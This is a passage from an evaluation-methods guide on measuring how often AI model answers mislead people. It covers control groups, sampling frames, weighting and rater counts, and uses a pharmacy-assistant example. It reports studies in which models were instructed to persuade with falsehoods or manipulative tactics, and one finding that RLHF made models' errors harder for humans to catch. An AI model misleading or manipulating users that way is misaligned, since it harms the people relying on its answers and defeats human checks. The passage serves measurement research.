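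However, asking beforehand can change what customers say afterwards. A customer who has just answered a question about blood thinners may notice that the assistant doesn't mention them. Another may repeat her original answer because she doesn't want to seem inconsistent. Both reactions would make the output look less misleading than it is in ordinary use. A customer who had never thought about blood thinners might instead take the assistant's silence as a sign that they were safe, which would make the output look more misleading.

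The evaluator can check for this by asking only half of each group beforehand. The results might look like this:

| | Misled rate after the supplement answer | Misled rate after the control output | Net misled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers asked beforehand | 27% | 18% | 9 points |
| Customers not asked beforehand | 35% | 20% | 15 points |

The 15 points are the better guide to ordinary use, because nobody quizzes customers before they open the assistant. But this check is expensive, because measuring the six-point gap between the two net rates to within six points either way would take about 780 customers in each of the four groups. A cheaper option is to ask the question a week earlier, among many others. The evaluator can also leave the question out and use the control group to estimate what customers would have believed without the answer.

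In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wanted an assistant to argue against participants' existing beliefs, so they had to measure those beliefs first. They asked each participant 30 questions and returned to only five, so participants couldn't tell which ones would matter. Because they asked everyone beforehand, their results can't show whether doing so had any effect.

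They also recorded how confident participants were, and used this to estimate how many would have changed their minds by chance. If *c* is a person's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated chance of switching is (1 − *c*) ÷ 2, so someone who is certain never switches, and someone with a confidence of 0.2 switches 40 per cent of the time. In one experiment, an assistant that had always been wrong still changed 61 per cent of participants' answers to a question they were unsure about. The chance baseline averaged 40 per cent, so the assistant's influence was closer to 21 percentage points. This baseline substitutes for a control group, and it is reliable only if people switch in the way the formula describes.

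### When an assistant is repeatedly wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to distrust an assistant that keeps misleading them. In their first three experiments, psychology students answered five questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, before and after discussing each one with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, some students had a helpful assistant that always argued for the right answer, some had an unhelpful one that always argued for the wrong answer, and some had one that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student's original answer. The researchers told students that the "advisor" might not always be correct, but not that it had been instructed to persuade them.

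Feedback greatly reduced how often the unhelpful assistant changed students' answers. Among the 123 students who learned the right answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant changed 95 per cent of answers in the final conversation and the unhelpful one changed 61 per cent. Among the 128 students who got no feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 per cent.

The third experiment, with 420 students, is the closest to a test of misleading outputs. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer, so every student who switched ended up with a false belief. Jones and colleagues also randomly assigned students to get feedback or not, which removed the concern that the two earlier groups had differed in some other way. Among students who had conversations, the share who adopted the wrong answer was as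 follows.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant had been right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Assistant had been wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance, so students without feedback showed no sign of learning to distrust an assistant that had been wrong in every conversation.

Other students saw only a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. The hints persuaded 17 per cent of students to adopt the wrong answer, and the conversations persuaded 42 per cent. The hint is another kind of control output because it shows how many people will accept a bare claim from an AI, and the conversation added 25 points to that figure.

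A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, using adults recruited online who all got feedback. Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83 per cent of conversations and with the human advisors in 65 per cent. The rate for GPT-5 was already 83 per cent in first conversations where it disagreed with the participant. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advice starts high and that people lose it only when they see evidence of mistakes.

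Most customers of the pharmacy assistant won't see such evidence. Someone who takes the supplement with her blood thinner and feels fine for a month may even decide the advice was good. An evaluator who shows respondents several answers should therefore wait until the end to reveal which were right, or the respondents will become more sceptical than customers have any reason to be.

These percentages don't measure how often an ordinary assistant's mistakes mislead people, because Jones and colleagues told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie. Most wrong answers from a real assistant are probably accidental. The advisors also relied heavily on false statements. Only 1.4 per cent of the conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones, so we can learn little from the experiments about true but incomplete answers like the one about the supplement.

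### Comparing a model before and after training

A developer may want to know whether a new version of a model misleads more people than the old one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this. The researchers had people check outputs from small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), without telling them which version had produced each output.

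For questions about long reading passages, the researchers recruited 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, and could consult the passage and the model's argument. For programming problems, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

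Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent for reading and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent for programming. The people in this study knew their job was to find errors, so they were probably warier than ordinary users.

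*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examines the code and concludes that major bugs may explain much of this result. In the reading task, a second model scored the answers during training but wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but couldn't check it. The model in training was given only the beginning of the passage. For more than 85 per cent of the questions, that wasn't enough to work out the answer, so the model could do little except learn to sound convincing.

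They then corrected one of the experiments by giving both models the full passage, switching to a newer model and revising the instructions. Training now raised accuracy to about 70 per cent, and they found no evidence that the model was learning to exploit the scoring. The original pattern did not return even when they cut the passages short again, which suggests that the pattern was fragile. The original team replied that the missing information was deliberate, because real supervisors often lack the time to check a long document.

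The critique removes most of the support this experiment gave to the claim that ordinary training on human feedback makes models more misleading, but it doesn't refute the claim. The critics corrected only one of the two reading experiments. The other, which produced the 24.1-point figure, had similar flaws. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or repeat any of the tests with people. They also accept that training on feedback can give models an incentive to mislead.

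The method is much less affected by whatever went wrong in the training, because people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. A developer can still give two versions of a model the same questions, hide which version wrote each answer, and count how many wrong answers people believe from each. Comparing the counts will show whether the new version is more misleading, but the developer has to examine the training separately to find out why.

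### Testing the model without people

Belief tests are slow and expensive, so a developer may prefer to test the model alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared testing the model alone with testing 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read invented scenarios about a patient at home, chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

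Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group did about as well as these users at choosing the level of care, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

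These results show why a control group matters. Overall, participants chose the right level of care only 43 per cent of the time, so an evaluator who tested only people with chatbots might have concluded that the chatbots misled more than half of them. But people without chatbots did about as badly, and the study found no significant net effect on this decision. The results for medical conditions are harder to treat as a misled rate, because someone who fails to name a condition may simply not know about it.

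The conversations show where the models' knowledge failed to reach users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, partly because users left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, users began by giving incomplete information. Only about a third of the models' suggestions were correct, and users often chose the wrong ones. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

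A test with a fixed answer would miss problems caused by what users leave out of their questions, so the evaluator could add a smaller study in which customers ask about the supplement in their own words.

These models date from 2024. Newer ones know more medicine and may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such improvements will help real users. A developer would have to run another test with people to find out.

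### Simulated users

Another way to save money is to have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated patients, which they told to have no medical knowledge and to consult the same chatbots. The simulated patients did better than real people on both tasks, choosing the right level of care 57.3 per cent of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time.

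Simulated patients mostly didn't struggle with the same scenarios as real people, so a developer would have trouble correcting for this. For level of care, the slope of the line relating real scores to simulated ones was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the chatbot, where a slope of 1 would mean that the scores rose together point for point. For medical conditions, the slopes were close to zero or slightly negative, so scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were no easier for real ones.

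The simulated patients' answers were also too similar to one another. Bean and colleagues ran each of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario ten times. In 26 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Real people given the same scenario disagreed much more.

The study doesn't establish why the simulations failed. One likely reason is that a language model passes on the details of a scenario more completely than a person does, and takes in more of the reply. Telling it to have no medical knowledge may also change the words it uses but not how it interprets the symptoms.

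In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication*, Camp and Ohno-Machado (2025) had language models respond to hospital discharge summaries as people with different levels of education. The models gave accurate and actionable guidance 88 per cent of the time, but the researchers found critical gaps that would have to be closed before clinics could rely on such simulations. For a belief test, the evaluator needs simulated customers who misunderstand the supplement answer as often as real customers do, and for the same reasons, so accuracy isn't the right goal.

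Newer models may be better at this. An evaluator could find out by running a belief test on 20 answers with both real and simulated customers and checking whether the same answers mislead both. Even if they don't, simulated customers are still useful for trying out the survey, for instance to find a confusing question before 800 people see it.

### Time, stakes and the chance to check

Real people can also behave differently in a study than at home. Wen and colleagues' reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. A three-minute limit may be realistic for a hurried user, but not for someone who thinks about an answer overnight. The pharmacy chain could check its logs for how long customers usually keep an answer open. If the typical time is 20 seconds, a survey that keeps the answer on the screen for two minutes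 will probably miss some misunderstandings.

Beliefs can also change after the survey ends. Jones and colleagues measured them immediately after each conversation, but a customer may read an answer on Monday and buy the supplement on Saturday. By then she may have forgotten the words "in healthy adults" and remember only that there were no serious side effects. The evaluator could survey the same customers again a week later, but would have to withhold the safety information until then. This is acceptable only if nobody in the study is likely to take the supplement in the meantime.

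The stakes in these experiments were low. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct decision about a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one, while Jones and colleagues paid no bonus for accuracy. Bean and colleagues paid everyone £2.25 to imagine being ill, and acknowledge that this omits the urgency and stress of a real emergency. Higher stakes might make people read more carefully, but a frightened person might accept the most reassuring answer. Recruiting customers who take blood thinners would help, because the question matters to them even in a survey.

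Many studies also stop people from checking what they read. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use outside sources and excluded 25 people who admitted doing so. This made the advisor's influence easier to measure but removed people who did what a careful customer would do. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research which found that relevant web search results help people recognise false answers. A ban on searching may therefore make an output look more misleading than it is in practice.

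Respondents who are allowed to look things up may do it more or less often than customers do. Those paid by the task have a reason to hurry, while others may look everything up because they suspect a test. The evaluator could allow half the respondents to search, record how many do, and compare the misled rates of the two halves. Respondents should also have the same sources that customers would have. For example, they should be able to ask a pharmacist when the study covers customers using the assistant in the shop, but not when it covers customers using it at midnight.

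## How the sample changes the measured rate

Two evaluators can run the same belief test on the same answers and report different misled rates because they recruited different people. If some groups of customers are easier to mislead than others, the result depends on how many people from each group take part:

overall misled rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the sample × group's misled rate)

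Suppose the pharmacy chain is choosing between two models for its medicine assistant. It sorts each customer into one of three groups and measures how often each model misleads each group.

| Group | Share of customers | Share of an online panel | Misled by model A | Misled by model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medically trained | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Frequent AI users | 55% | 85% | 20% | 28% |
| Older first-time users | 40% | 10% | 50% | 30% |

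Among the chain's customers, the overall rates are:

model A: 0.05 × 5% + 0.55 × 20% + 0.40 × 50% ≈ 31%

model B: 0.05 × 5% + 0.55 × 28% + 0.40 × 30% ≈ 28%

An evaluator who recruits from the online panel gets a different result:

model A: 0.05 × 5% + 0.85 × 20% + 0.10 × 50% ≈ 22%

model B: 0.05 × 5% + 0.85 × 28% + 0.10 × 30% ≈ 27%

The chain would choose A if it relied on the panel's figures, even though A misleads more of the chain's customers. Both pairs of figures are calculated correctly, but only the first pair describes the people who use the assistant.

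The chain can choose correctly without knowing the exact shares. If medically trained people stay at 5 per cent, A misleads more people than B whenever older first-time users make up more than about 27 per cent of the total. If the chain knows that older first-time users make up between 35 and 45 per cent, it can safely choose B.

If one model misleads a smaller share of every group, it will have the lower overall rate on any mix of groups, provided both models are tested on the same mix. Suppose the developer improves A so that it misleads 18 per cent of frequent AI users and 45 per cent of older first-time users, and tests the new version on the chain's customers. The overall rate is 28 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the old version on the panel. The new version looks worse, although it is better for both groups and no worse for the medically trained.

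### Weighting the answers

An evaluator who has already surveyed the panel can try to correct the result by *weighting*, which means counting some respondents more heavily than others. Each respondent's weight is their group's share of customers divided by its share of the panel. Older first-time users get a weight of 4 (40 ÷ 10), frequent AI users about 0.65 (55 ÷ 85) and medically trained people 1. In a panel of 1,000, the 100 older first-time users count as 400. The weighted rates are 31 per cent for A and 28 per cent for B, the same as among customers.

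This works only if the older people on the panel respond to the answers as older customers do. They may not, since someone who has signed up to take surveys online is probably more comfortable with computers than someone who asks the assistant a question at a screen in the shop. Suppose A misleads only 35 per cent of the panel's older first-time users, compared with 50 per cent of the chain's. The weighted rate for A is now:

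0.05 × 5% + 0.55 × 20% + 0.40 × 35% ≈ 25%

The true figure is still 31 per cent. If B misleads 30 per cent of older first-time users both on the panel and in the shops, its weighted rate is 28 per cent, and the chain would again choose the wrong model. Weighting corrects the older group's share of the sample, but it can't change which older people were sampled.

Diamond and colleagues make the same point about political surveys, where weighting can't make an unusual group of Republicans typical. They add that the surveyor has to know each group's true share of the population, because otherwise the weights are largely guesses. The chain may know its customers' ages from loyalty cards but not how many of them have used an AI system before.

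Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because giving the 100 older respondents more weight doesn't add any respondents. In this example, the weighted rate for A has a margin of error of about four percentage points, compared with about three for a random sample of 1,000 customers. Very large weights are riskier still. Diamond and colleagues cite a 2016 *New York Times* article about a 19-year-old man in Illinois who was distorting national polling averages, and they recommend capping each respondent's weight.

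The chain could check the panel by showing A's answer to 100 older first-time users in its shops. If about 50 of them form the false belief, compared with 35 per cent on the panel, the chain should recruit older customers directly instead of relying on the weights.

### People missing from the list

A panel is one kind of sampling frame, the source from which an evaluator draws respondents. Frames rarely match the target population (the people the evaluation is meant to describe) exactly, and this mismatch is called *coverage error*. An *underinclusive* frame leaves out some of the target population, and an *overinclusive* frame includes people outside it.

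The damage from an underinclusive frame depends on how many people it omits and how different they are:

measured rate − true rate = share left out × (rate among those covered − rate among those left out)

Suppose the chain invites respondents through its phone app, and none of the older first-time users have the app. The frame then leaves out 40 per cent of customers. Model A misleads about 19 per cent of customers with the app and 50 per cent of those without it, so the error is 0.40 × (19 − 50), or about −12 percentage points, and the measured rate is 19 per cent instead of 31. The same omission causes an error of less than 2 points for model B, because B misleads 26 per cent of customers with the app and 30 per cent of those without it.

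The evaluator usually doesn't know the rate among the people left out, but it must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, which limits how wrong the result can be. If the app survey covers 60 per cent of customers and finds that A misleads 19 per cent of those, the rate for all customers could be from 11 to 51 per cent. If the frame left out only 5 per cent of customers, that range would be 5 points wide. Reducing the share left out is the safest remedy because it works even when nobody can guess how the missing people would respond.

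Sometimes the direction of the error is easy to guess. Diamond and colleagues describe a survey about running shoes that recruits people at running events. Runners at these events probably know the brands better than other buyers do, so the survey would exaggerate how widely a design is recognised. An evaluator who recruits respondents from a forum for AI enthusiasts might make a similar mistake. But Diamond and colleagues also describe a survey about a painkiller that included only people who used the plaintiff's brand, where it was unclear whether users of other brands would be more or less confused.

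An overinclusive frame is usually easier to correct. Suppose the chain recruits from its loyalty-card list, and a fifth of the people on it have never opened the assistant. If A's answer misleads only 10 per cent of them, the measured rate falls from 31 to 27 per cent. The evaluator can ask respondents whether they have used the assistant and drop those who haven't. If nothing in the survey identifies the non-users, their answers still count towards the rate.

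A screening question can influence the answers that follow. Diamond and colleagues describe a survey that asked doctors whether they prescribed certain drugs, and then asked what the letters "XL" brought to mind. A court found that the first question had primed the doctors to name a drug. Screening people with a question about blood thinners carries the same risk as asking about their beliefs beforehand, so the chain should ask it a few days before the test.

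The formula also applies when the list is complete but some people ignore the invitation. The non-responders are then the people left out. Diamond and colleagues report that surveys with quite different response rates have often produced similar results, and that it matters more whether those who respond are like those who don't. The two groups may differ for the supplement answer, because a customer who is too ill or too busy to take a survey may also read the assistant's answers less carefully.

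### Where respondents come from

In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection. This lets the evaluator estimate the misled rate without systematic error, apart from non-response, and calculate a proper margin of error. Diamond and colleagues cite an unusually extensive comparison, using 40 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys, in which probability samples were more accurate than samples of volunteers. They also cite research showing that a large sample is no substitute for a representative one, since big but unrepresentative surveys greatly overestimated how many Americans had been vaccinated against Covid-19.

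Probability samples of the general public are expensive, so most evaluators use volunteers. A *managed panel* is a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys for payment. The company that runs it can select respondents to match the target population on age, sex or income. Most surveys in American trademark and advertising cases now use such panels. On a *crowdwork platform*, such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, people choose tasks from a list, and researchers have less control over who takes part. Respondents from either source can match customers on every characteristic the evaluator has measured and still differ in others, such as how readily they believe what they read on a screen.

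The pharmacy chain can invite a random sample of people who have used the assistant, which outside researchers usually can't do. It should draw the sample from a list of users, not conversations. If one customer has had 50 conversations and 50 others have had one each, a conversation picked at random is as likely to belong to the first customer as to the other 50 combined. Inviting people through a pop-up in the assistant causes the same problem, since frequent users see more pop-ups.

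A list of current users also omits part of the target population, such as people who hear the assistant's answers from someone else, people who will start using it next month, and people who stopped because it gave them bad advice. If the chain is about to put the assistant in 200 more shops, current users may be younger and more enthusiastic than the new ones.

Whichever source the evaluator uses, some respondents may get an AI system to answer for them. In the belief test of the supplement answer, the misled rates in the two groups were 35 and 20 per cent. If a fifth of each group paste the survey questions into a chatbot that answers correctly, these rates fall to 28 and 16 per cent, and the net misled rate falls from 15 points to 12, because the survey is partly measuring the chatbot's answers instead of the respondents' beliefs. If a rater does this in a rating task, the evaluator is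 using an AI judge without knowing it.

People who are paid per survey have an obvious reason to consult a second chatbot and to hide it, so asking them probably won't reveal how common it is. The evaluator can stop respondents from leaving the browser window, but not from using a phone. The evaluator could also run part of the test in person and see whether the misled rate is higher there. Real customers may consult a second chatbot too, but they do it to decide what to take rather than to finish a survey quickly.

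Diamond and colleagues say that a sample of volunteers is generally good enough for an experiment that compares randomly assigned groups, such as a test of the net misled rate. Many of the volunteers' peculiarities affect both groups equally and so cancel out. If an answer raises the misled rate by 15 points among every kind of customer, any mix of customers will give 15 points. But if the effect differs between kinds of people, the mix matters again. Suppose model A's net misled rate is 0 among the medically trained, 8 points among frequent AI users and 30 points among older first-time users. The overall net rate is then 16 points among the chain's customers and 10 points on the online panel. Random assignment ensures that the 10 points are a real effect of the answer on the panel, but not that customers would respond the same way.

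### Results from three countries

Google DeepMind ran one of the largest experiments on how people's reactions to an AI system vary from place to place. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, recruited 10,101 people through crowdwork platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Participants considered either a public policy or a choice between two investment funds or two invented health supplements. They rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 at the start and again at the end.

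In between, two thirds of the participants discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. For half of this group, the instructions also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The remaining third read a set of cards that favoured one side. Akbulut and colleagues then measured whether people had changed sides or moved further in the direction they already leaned, and whether they would act on their view, for example by giving up part of their payment for a trial of the supplement.

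The size of the effect depended heavily on the topic. In the investment task, the model with manipulative instructions persuaded 65 per cent of people who had started on the other side, compared with 35 per cent for the cards. In the supplement task, the figures were 55 and 46 per cent. This gap may be smaller partly because the supplement cards were unusually persuasive, since they took the form of reviews from a focus group. The percentages measure how many people switched, not how many were misled. The two supplements involved a real trade-off between strength and side effects, so someone could switch without coming to believe anything false.

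Akbulut and colleagues compared the countries on four outcomes in each of the three domains. On all 12, at least two countries differed by more than chance would explain. India differed from the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons. Differences between the United States and the United Kingdom were less common, and more than half of those comparisons showed no significant difference. (The paper gives the count as 9 out of 14, although its design allows for only 12.)

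On health and public policy, Indian participants were less likely than the others to become more convinced of their initial view, but more likely to promise an action or give up money. An evaluator might therefore have judged Indian participants the hardest to influence if they measured only beliefs, and the easiest if they measured only actions.

These results are a good reason not to use a rate measured in London as an estimate for Delhi. They don't show that the AI system had a different effect in each country, because the comparisons combined people who had talked to the model with people who had read the cards. Suppose 40 per cent of Indian participants changed their minds after talking to the model and 30 per cent after reading the cards, and the British figures were 30 and 20 per cent. The combined rates would differ clearly, at about 37 and 27 per cent, but the model would have added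 10 points in both countries. In the terms used for the pharmacy assistant, the results suggest that the misled rate may differ between countries, but they don't establish whether the net misled rate does.

The materials also varied by country. British and American participants chose between the same two investment funds, while Indian participants chose between two Indian funds with different expected returns. Akbulut and colleagues adapted the tasks to make them realistic in each country, but some of the gap between India and the other two countries may come from these differences. Workers on an Indian crowdwork platform may also differ from other people in India at least as much as they differ from workers on a British platform.

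The experiment also shows that the choice of participants can affect what the model says. With manipulative instructions, Gemini used at least one of the tactics the researchers tracked in 30 per cent of its public policy replies to real participants, and in 65 per cent when another language model played the participant. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants converse, but they were also able to instruct the model more aggressively when no real person would read its replies. If customers ask the pharmacy assistant questions in their own words, a study with too few older first-time users may miss the answers those customers would get.

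### Which differences between people matter

A characteristic distorts the measured rate of misled users only if it affects both who takes part and who is misled. An online panel may have too few left-handed people, but this doesn't change the rate unless left-handed people are more or less likely to be misled by advice about medicines. Age, education, medical knowledge and experience with AI are more likely to distort the rate, so researchers should record all four.

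A study shouldn't assume it knows which way its sample will shift the measured rate. The rates for models A and B are invented, and frequent AI users could be easier to mislead than beginners because they have got used to accepting answers. Jones and colleagues' results for students who received no feedback suggest that experience alone may not make people sceptical. Shi and colleagues also found no clear benefit from self-rated knowledge of AI, but with only 34 participants they could have missed any relationship that wasn't strong.

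Akbulut and colleagues asked participants about their AI literacy, their attitudes to AI and, where relevant, their financial literacy or interest in their own health. The significance tests they list compare only countries and versions of the experiment, so they don't show whether any of these characteristics made people easier to influence. An evaluator could use the same questions to find out.

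The choice of model can also depend on which characteristic is responsible for a group's high rate. The "older first-time users" in the example are both old and inexperienced, and the evaluator can't tell from the survey which of these makes model A mislead them more often. If it is inexperience, the problem will shrink as they get used to the assistant. Suppose half of them become frequent users over the next year, and A then misleads 20 per cent of that half, like other frequent users, while B misleads 28 per cent. The overall rates become 25 per cent for A and 27 per cent for B, so A is the better choice. If age is responsible, A's rate stays at 31 per cent and B is still better. To separate the two explanations, the evaluator would need to include older people who use AI often and younger people who have never tried it.

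### How many people should see each output

The evaluator also has to decide how many people to ask about each answer. With money for 1,000 responses, it could ask one person about each of 1,000 answers or 20 people about each of 50.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of research at Google, Korn and Welty (2026) compare the choice between more items and more raters per item to judging a restaurant. A thousand people could each try one meal, or 20 people could all try the same 50 meals. They say AI researchers usually settle for one to five raters per item but often need more than ten. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the summary, gives a more complicated answer that depends on how the researcher uses the ratings.

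Pandita and colleagues built a simulation from existing ratings of toxic comments, unsafe chatbot conversations, offensive text and tweets about jobs. It generated human ratings and the output of two imaginary models. The first model's answers followed the same pattern as the human ratings, and the second was deliberately made worse by mixing random noise into that pattern. The researchers then varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item to see which combinations were enough to reliably tell the two models apart.

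The study compared several ways of scoring a model. *Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. *Total variation* compares the full spread of answers. If 65 per cent of people call a comment harmless and 35 per cent call it toxic, and a model's answers split evenly, the total variation is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30. The table shows the smallest budget that worked when noise made up 30 per cent of the worse model's pattern, and the best number of ratings per item at that budget.

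| Ratings simulated | Accuracy: total ratings (per item) | Total variation: total ratings (per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Unsafe conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive text | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

When the metric was accuracy, one or two ratings per item worked best in every case except the last, where raters chose from 12 answers. Extra ratings make the most common answer more stable for both models, which narrows the gap between them, and the budget then covers fewer items. Measuring total variation requires many ratings per item, because one or two can't show how opinion is spread.

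Other studies seem to conflict because they have different aims. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) recommends spending the budget on more items, but it compared only one and two ratings per item, and its aim was a stable ranking of systems. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible.

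None of the ratings in *Forest vs Tree* concerned misleading outputs, and Pandita and colleagues did not collect new ratings to check the simulation. The simulation also treated every rating as independent, but in practice one person often rates many items, and a suspicious rater may flag most of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found that accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed. For toxic comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the smallest number of ratings that worked for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. An evaluator therefore gets less information from 1,000 ratings by 50 customers than from a single rating by each of 1,000 customers.

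In a belief test, the best way to divide respondents among answers depends on whether the evaluator wants an average rate for the assistant or a rate for each answer. Suppose the assistant's answers mislead 35 per cent of customers on average, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points across answers, and each of 1,000 respondents reads one answer.

| Answers tested | People per answer | Margin of error for the average | Margin of error for one answer that misleads 35% |
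|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 points | Too few people to estimate |
| 50 | 20 | 6 points | 21 points |
| 10 | 100 | 13 points | 9 points |

Asking one person about each answer gives the most precise average. But it can't distinguish an assistant that misleads everyone with 35 per cent of its answers from one that misleads 35 per cent of people with every answer. In the first case, the developer should find and fix the bad answers. In the second, every answer has a fault, such as a missing warning, that misleads only some people. The evaluator needs to ask several people about each answer to tell these cases apart.

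### What a majority vote hides

Researchers often combine several people's responses to an item by majority vote. Korn and Welty point out that two comments can have the same majority label even though opinion is much more divided about one of them. If only a minority of respondents is misled by each item, majority voting can produce a misled rate of zero.

Suppose each of the assistant's answers leaves 35 per cent of customers believing something false. The evaluator tests each answer on a different random group of customers and counts it as misleading if more than half the group end up with the false belief.

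| Customers per answer | Share of answers counted as misleading | Average share of customers misled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 28% | 35% |
| 5 | 24% | 35% |
| 11 | 15% | 35% |
| 101 | 0.1% | 35% |

As the groups get larger, they reflect the true 35 per cent more closely, so fewer of them contain a misled majority by chance. An evaluator who pays for larger groups therefore reports fewer misleading answers, and eventually almost none. With groups that large, an assistant whose answers each misled 5 per cent of customers would get the same near-zero score, while one whose answers each misled 55 per cent would score close to 100 per cent.

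A majority vote makes sense when raters are judging a fact about the text, such as whether it contains a warning about blood thinners. If four out of five raters find the warning, the fifth probably missed it, and the vote corrects the mistake. But when the evaluator is measuring respondents' beliefs, every mistaken respondent has to be counted. A customer who thinks the supplement is safe with her blood thinner still thinks so even if four other customers know better.

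Majority voting is especially likely to hide harm to a minority. If every answer from model A misleads 31 per cent of customers overall but half of the older first-time users, most people in a large sample that matches the chain's customers will vote that each answer is fine.

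## Justifying and reporting the choice

The pharmacy chain's misled rate for model A is 31 per cent among its customers and 22 per cent on an online panel. Readers of either figure need to know whom the evaluator asked and why. "We recruited 1,000 adults online" leaves out the reason. A justification has to connect the claim the evaluator wants to make, the people the claim is about, and the people who took part.

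### Matching people to claims

A study can support one claim about the assistant and be useless for another.

| Claim | People who can support it | People who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is factually sound | Pharmacists who write and check reference answers | Customers, buyers |
| Customers are not misled | Customers whose beliefs the evaluator scores against the reference answer | Pharmacists, buyers, customers who say only whether they felt misled |
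| Buyers understood the system's limits | People who saw the vendor's material and help decide what to buy | Customers, the vendor's staff, pharmacists with no say in the purchase |
| Model A misleads less than model B | Customers randomly assigned to one model or the other, in the same mix as real users | A panel with a different mix, or raters who spot one model's errors more easily |

The claim that customers are not misled also needs to specify a rate, because no survey can show that an answer misleads nobody. Even if none of 323 customers surveyed held the false belief, the true rate could be as high as about 0.9 per cent, or 900 of every 100,000 customers who read the answer. A survey could support the claim that fewer than 5 per cent of customers hold the false belief after reading the answer.

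### Four disclosures

Diamond and colleagues ask the writers of a survey report to explain four things:

1. whom the survey is meant to describe (the target population);
2. where the respondents came from (the sampling frame);
3. how these two groups differ;
4. how the mismatch has probably affected the results.

Evaluators often leave out the last item. They acknowledge a difference by writing "our sample may not generalise", but don't say whether the measured rate is probably too high or too low.

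*Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, a survey of where Americans take their health questions, is a more helpful example. It recruited all its participants from Prolific, and it warns that people there tend to be technically proficient and may be more likely than the general population to use language models. Most participants still turned first to search engines. If language model users were overrepresented in the sample, search engines probably lead by even more among the public, so this bias doesn't weaken the main finding. The same bias would have undermined a finding that most people preferred chatbots.

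Evaluators who buy respondents from a panel company may not know enough to make these disclosures. Diamond and colleagues cite a 2012 hearing in which a court excluded a survey because the expert presenting it didn't know how it was administered, how the panel was selected or how the answers were weighted. An evaluator should get this information from the company before paying for the survey.

### Do published reasons hold up?

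Shi and colleagues tested whether people notice manipulative chatbot replies. They required participants to be adults who were fluent in English and had used a language model "at least 5 times in the past month". They explain that active users are the most likely to encounter manipulation, and that people with very little experience often lack stable expectations of chatbots, which makes it hard to interpret whether a reply strikes them as unusual.

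Both reasons suit a study of what active users recognise. But the difficulty of interpreting newcomers' reactions would be a poor reason to exclude them from a belief test. People who don't know how chatbots behave may be easier to mislead, and an evaluator can still ask them whether a supplement is safe.

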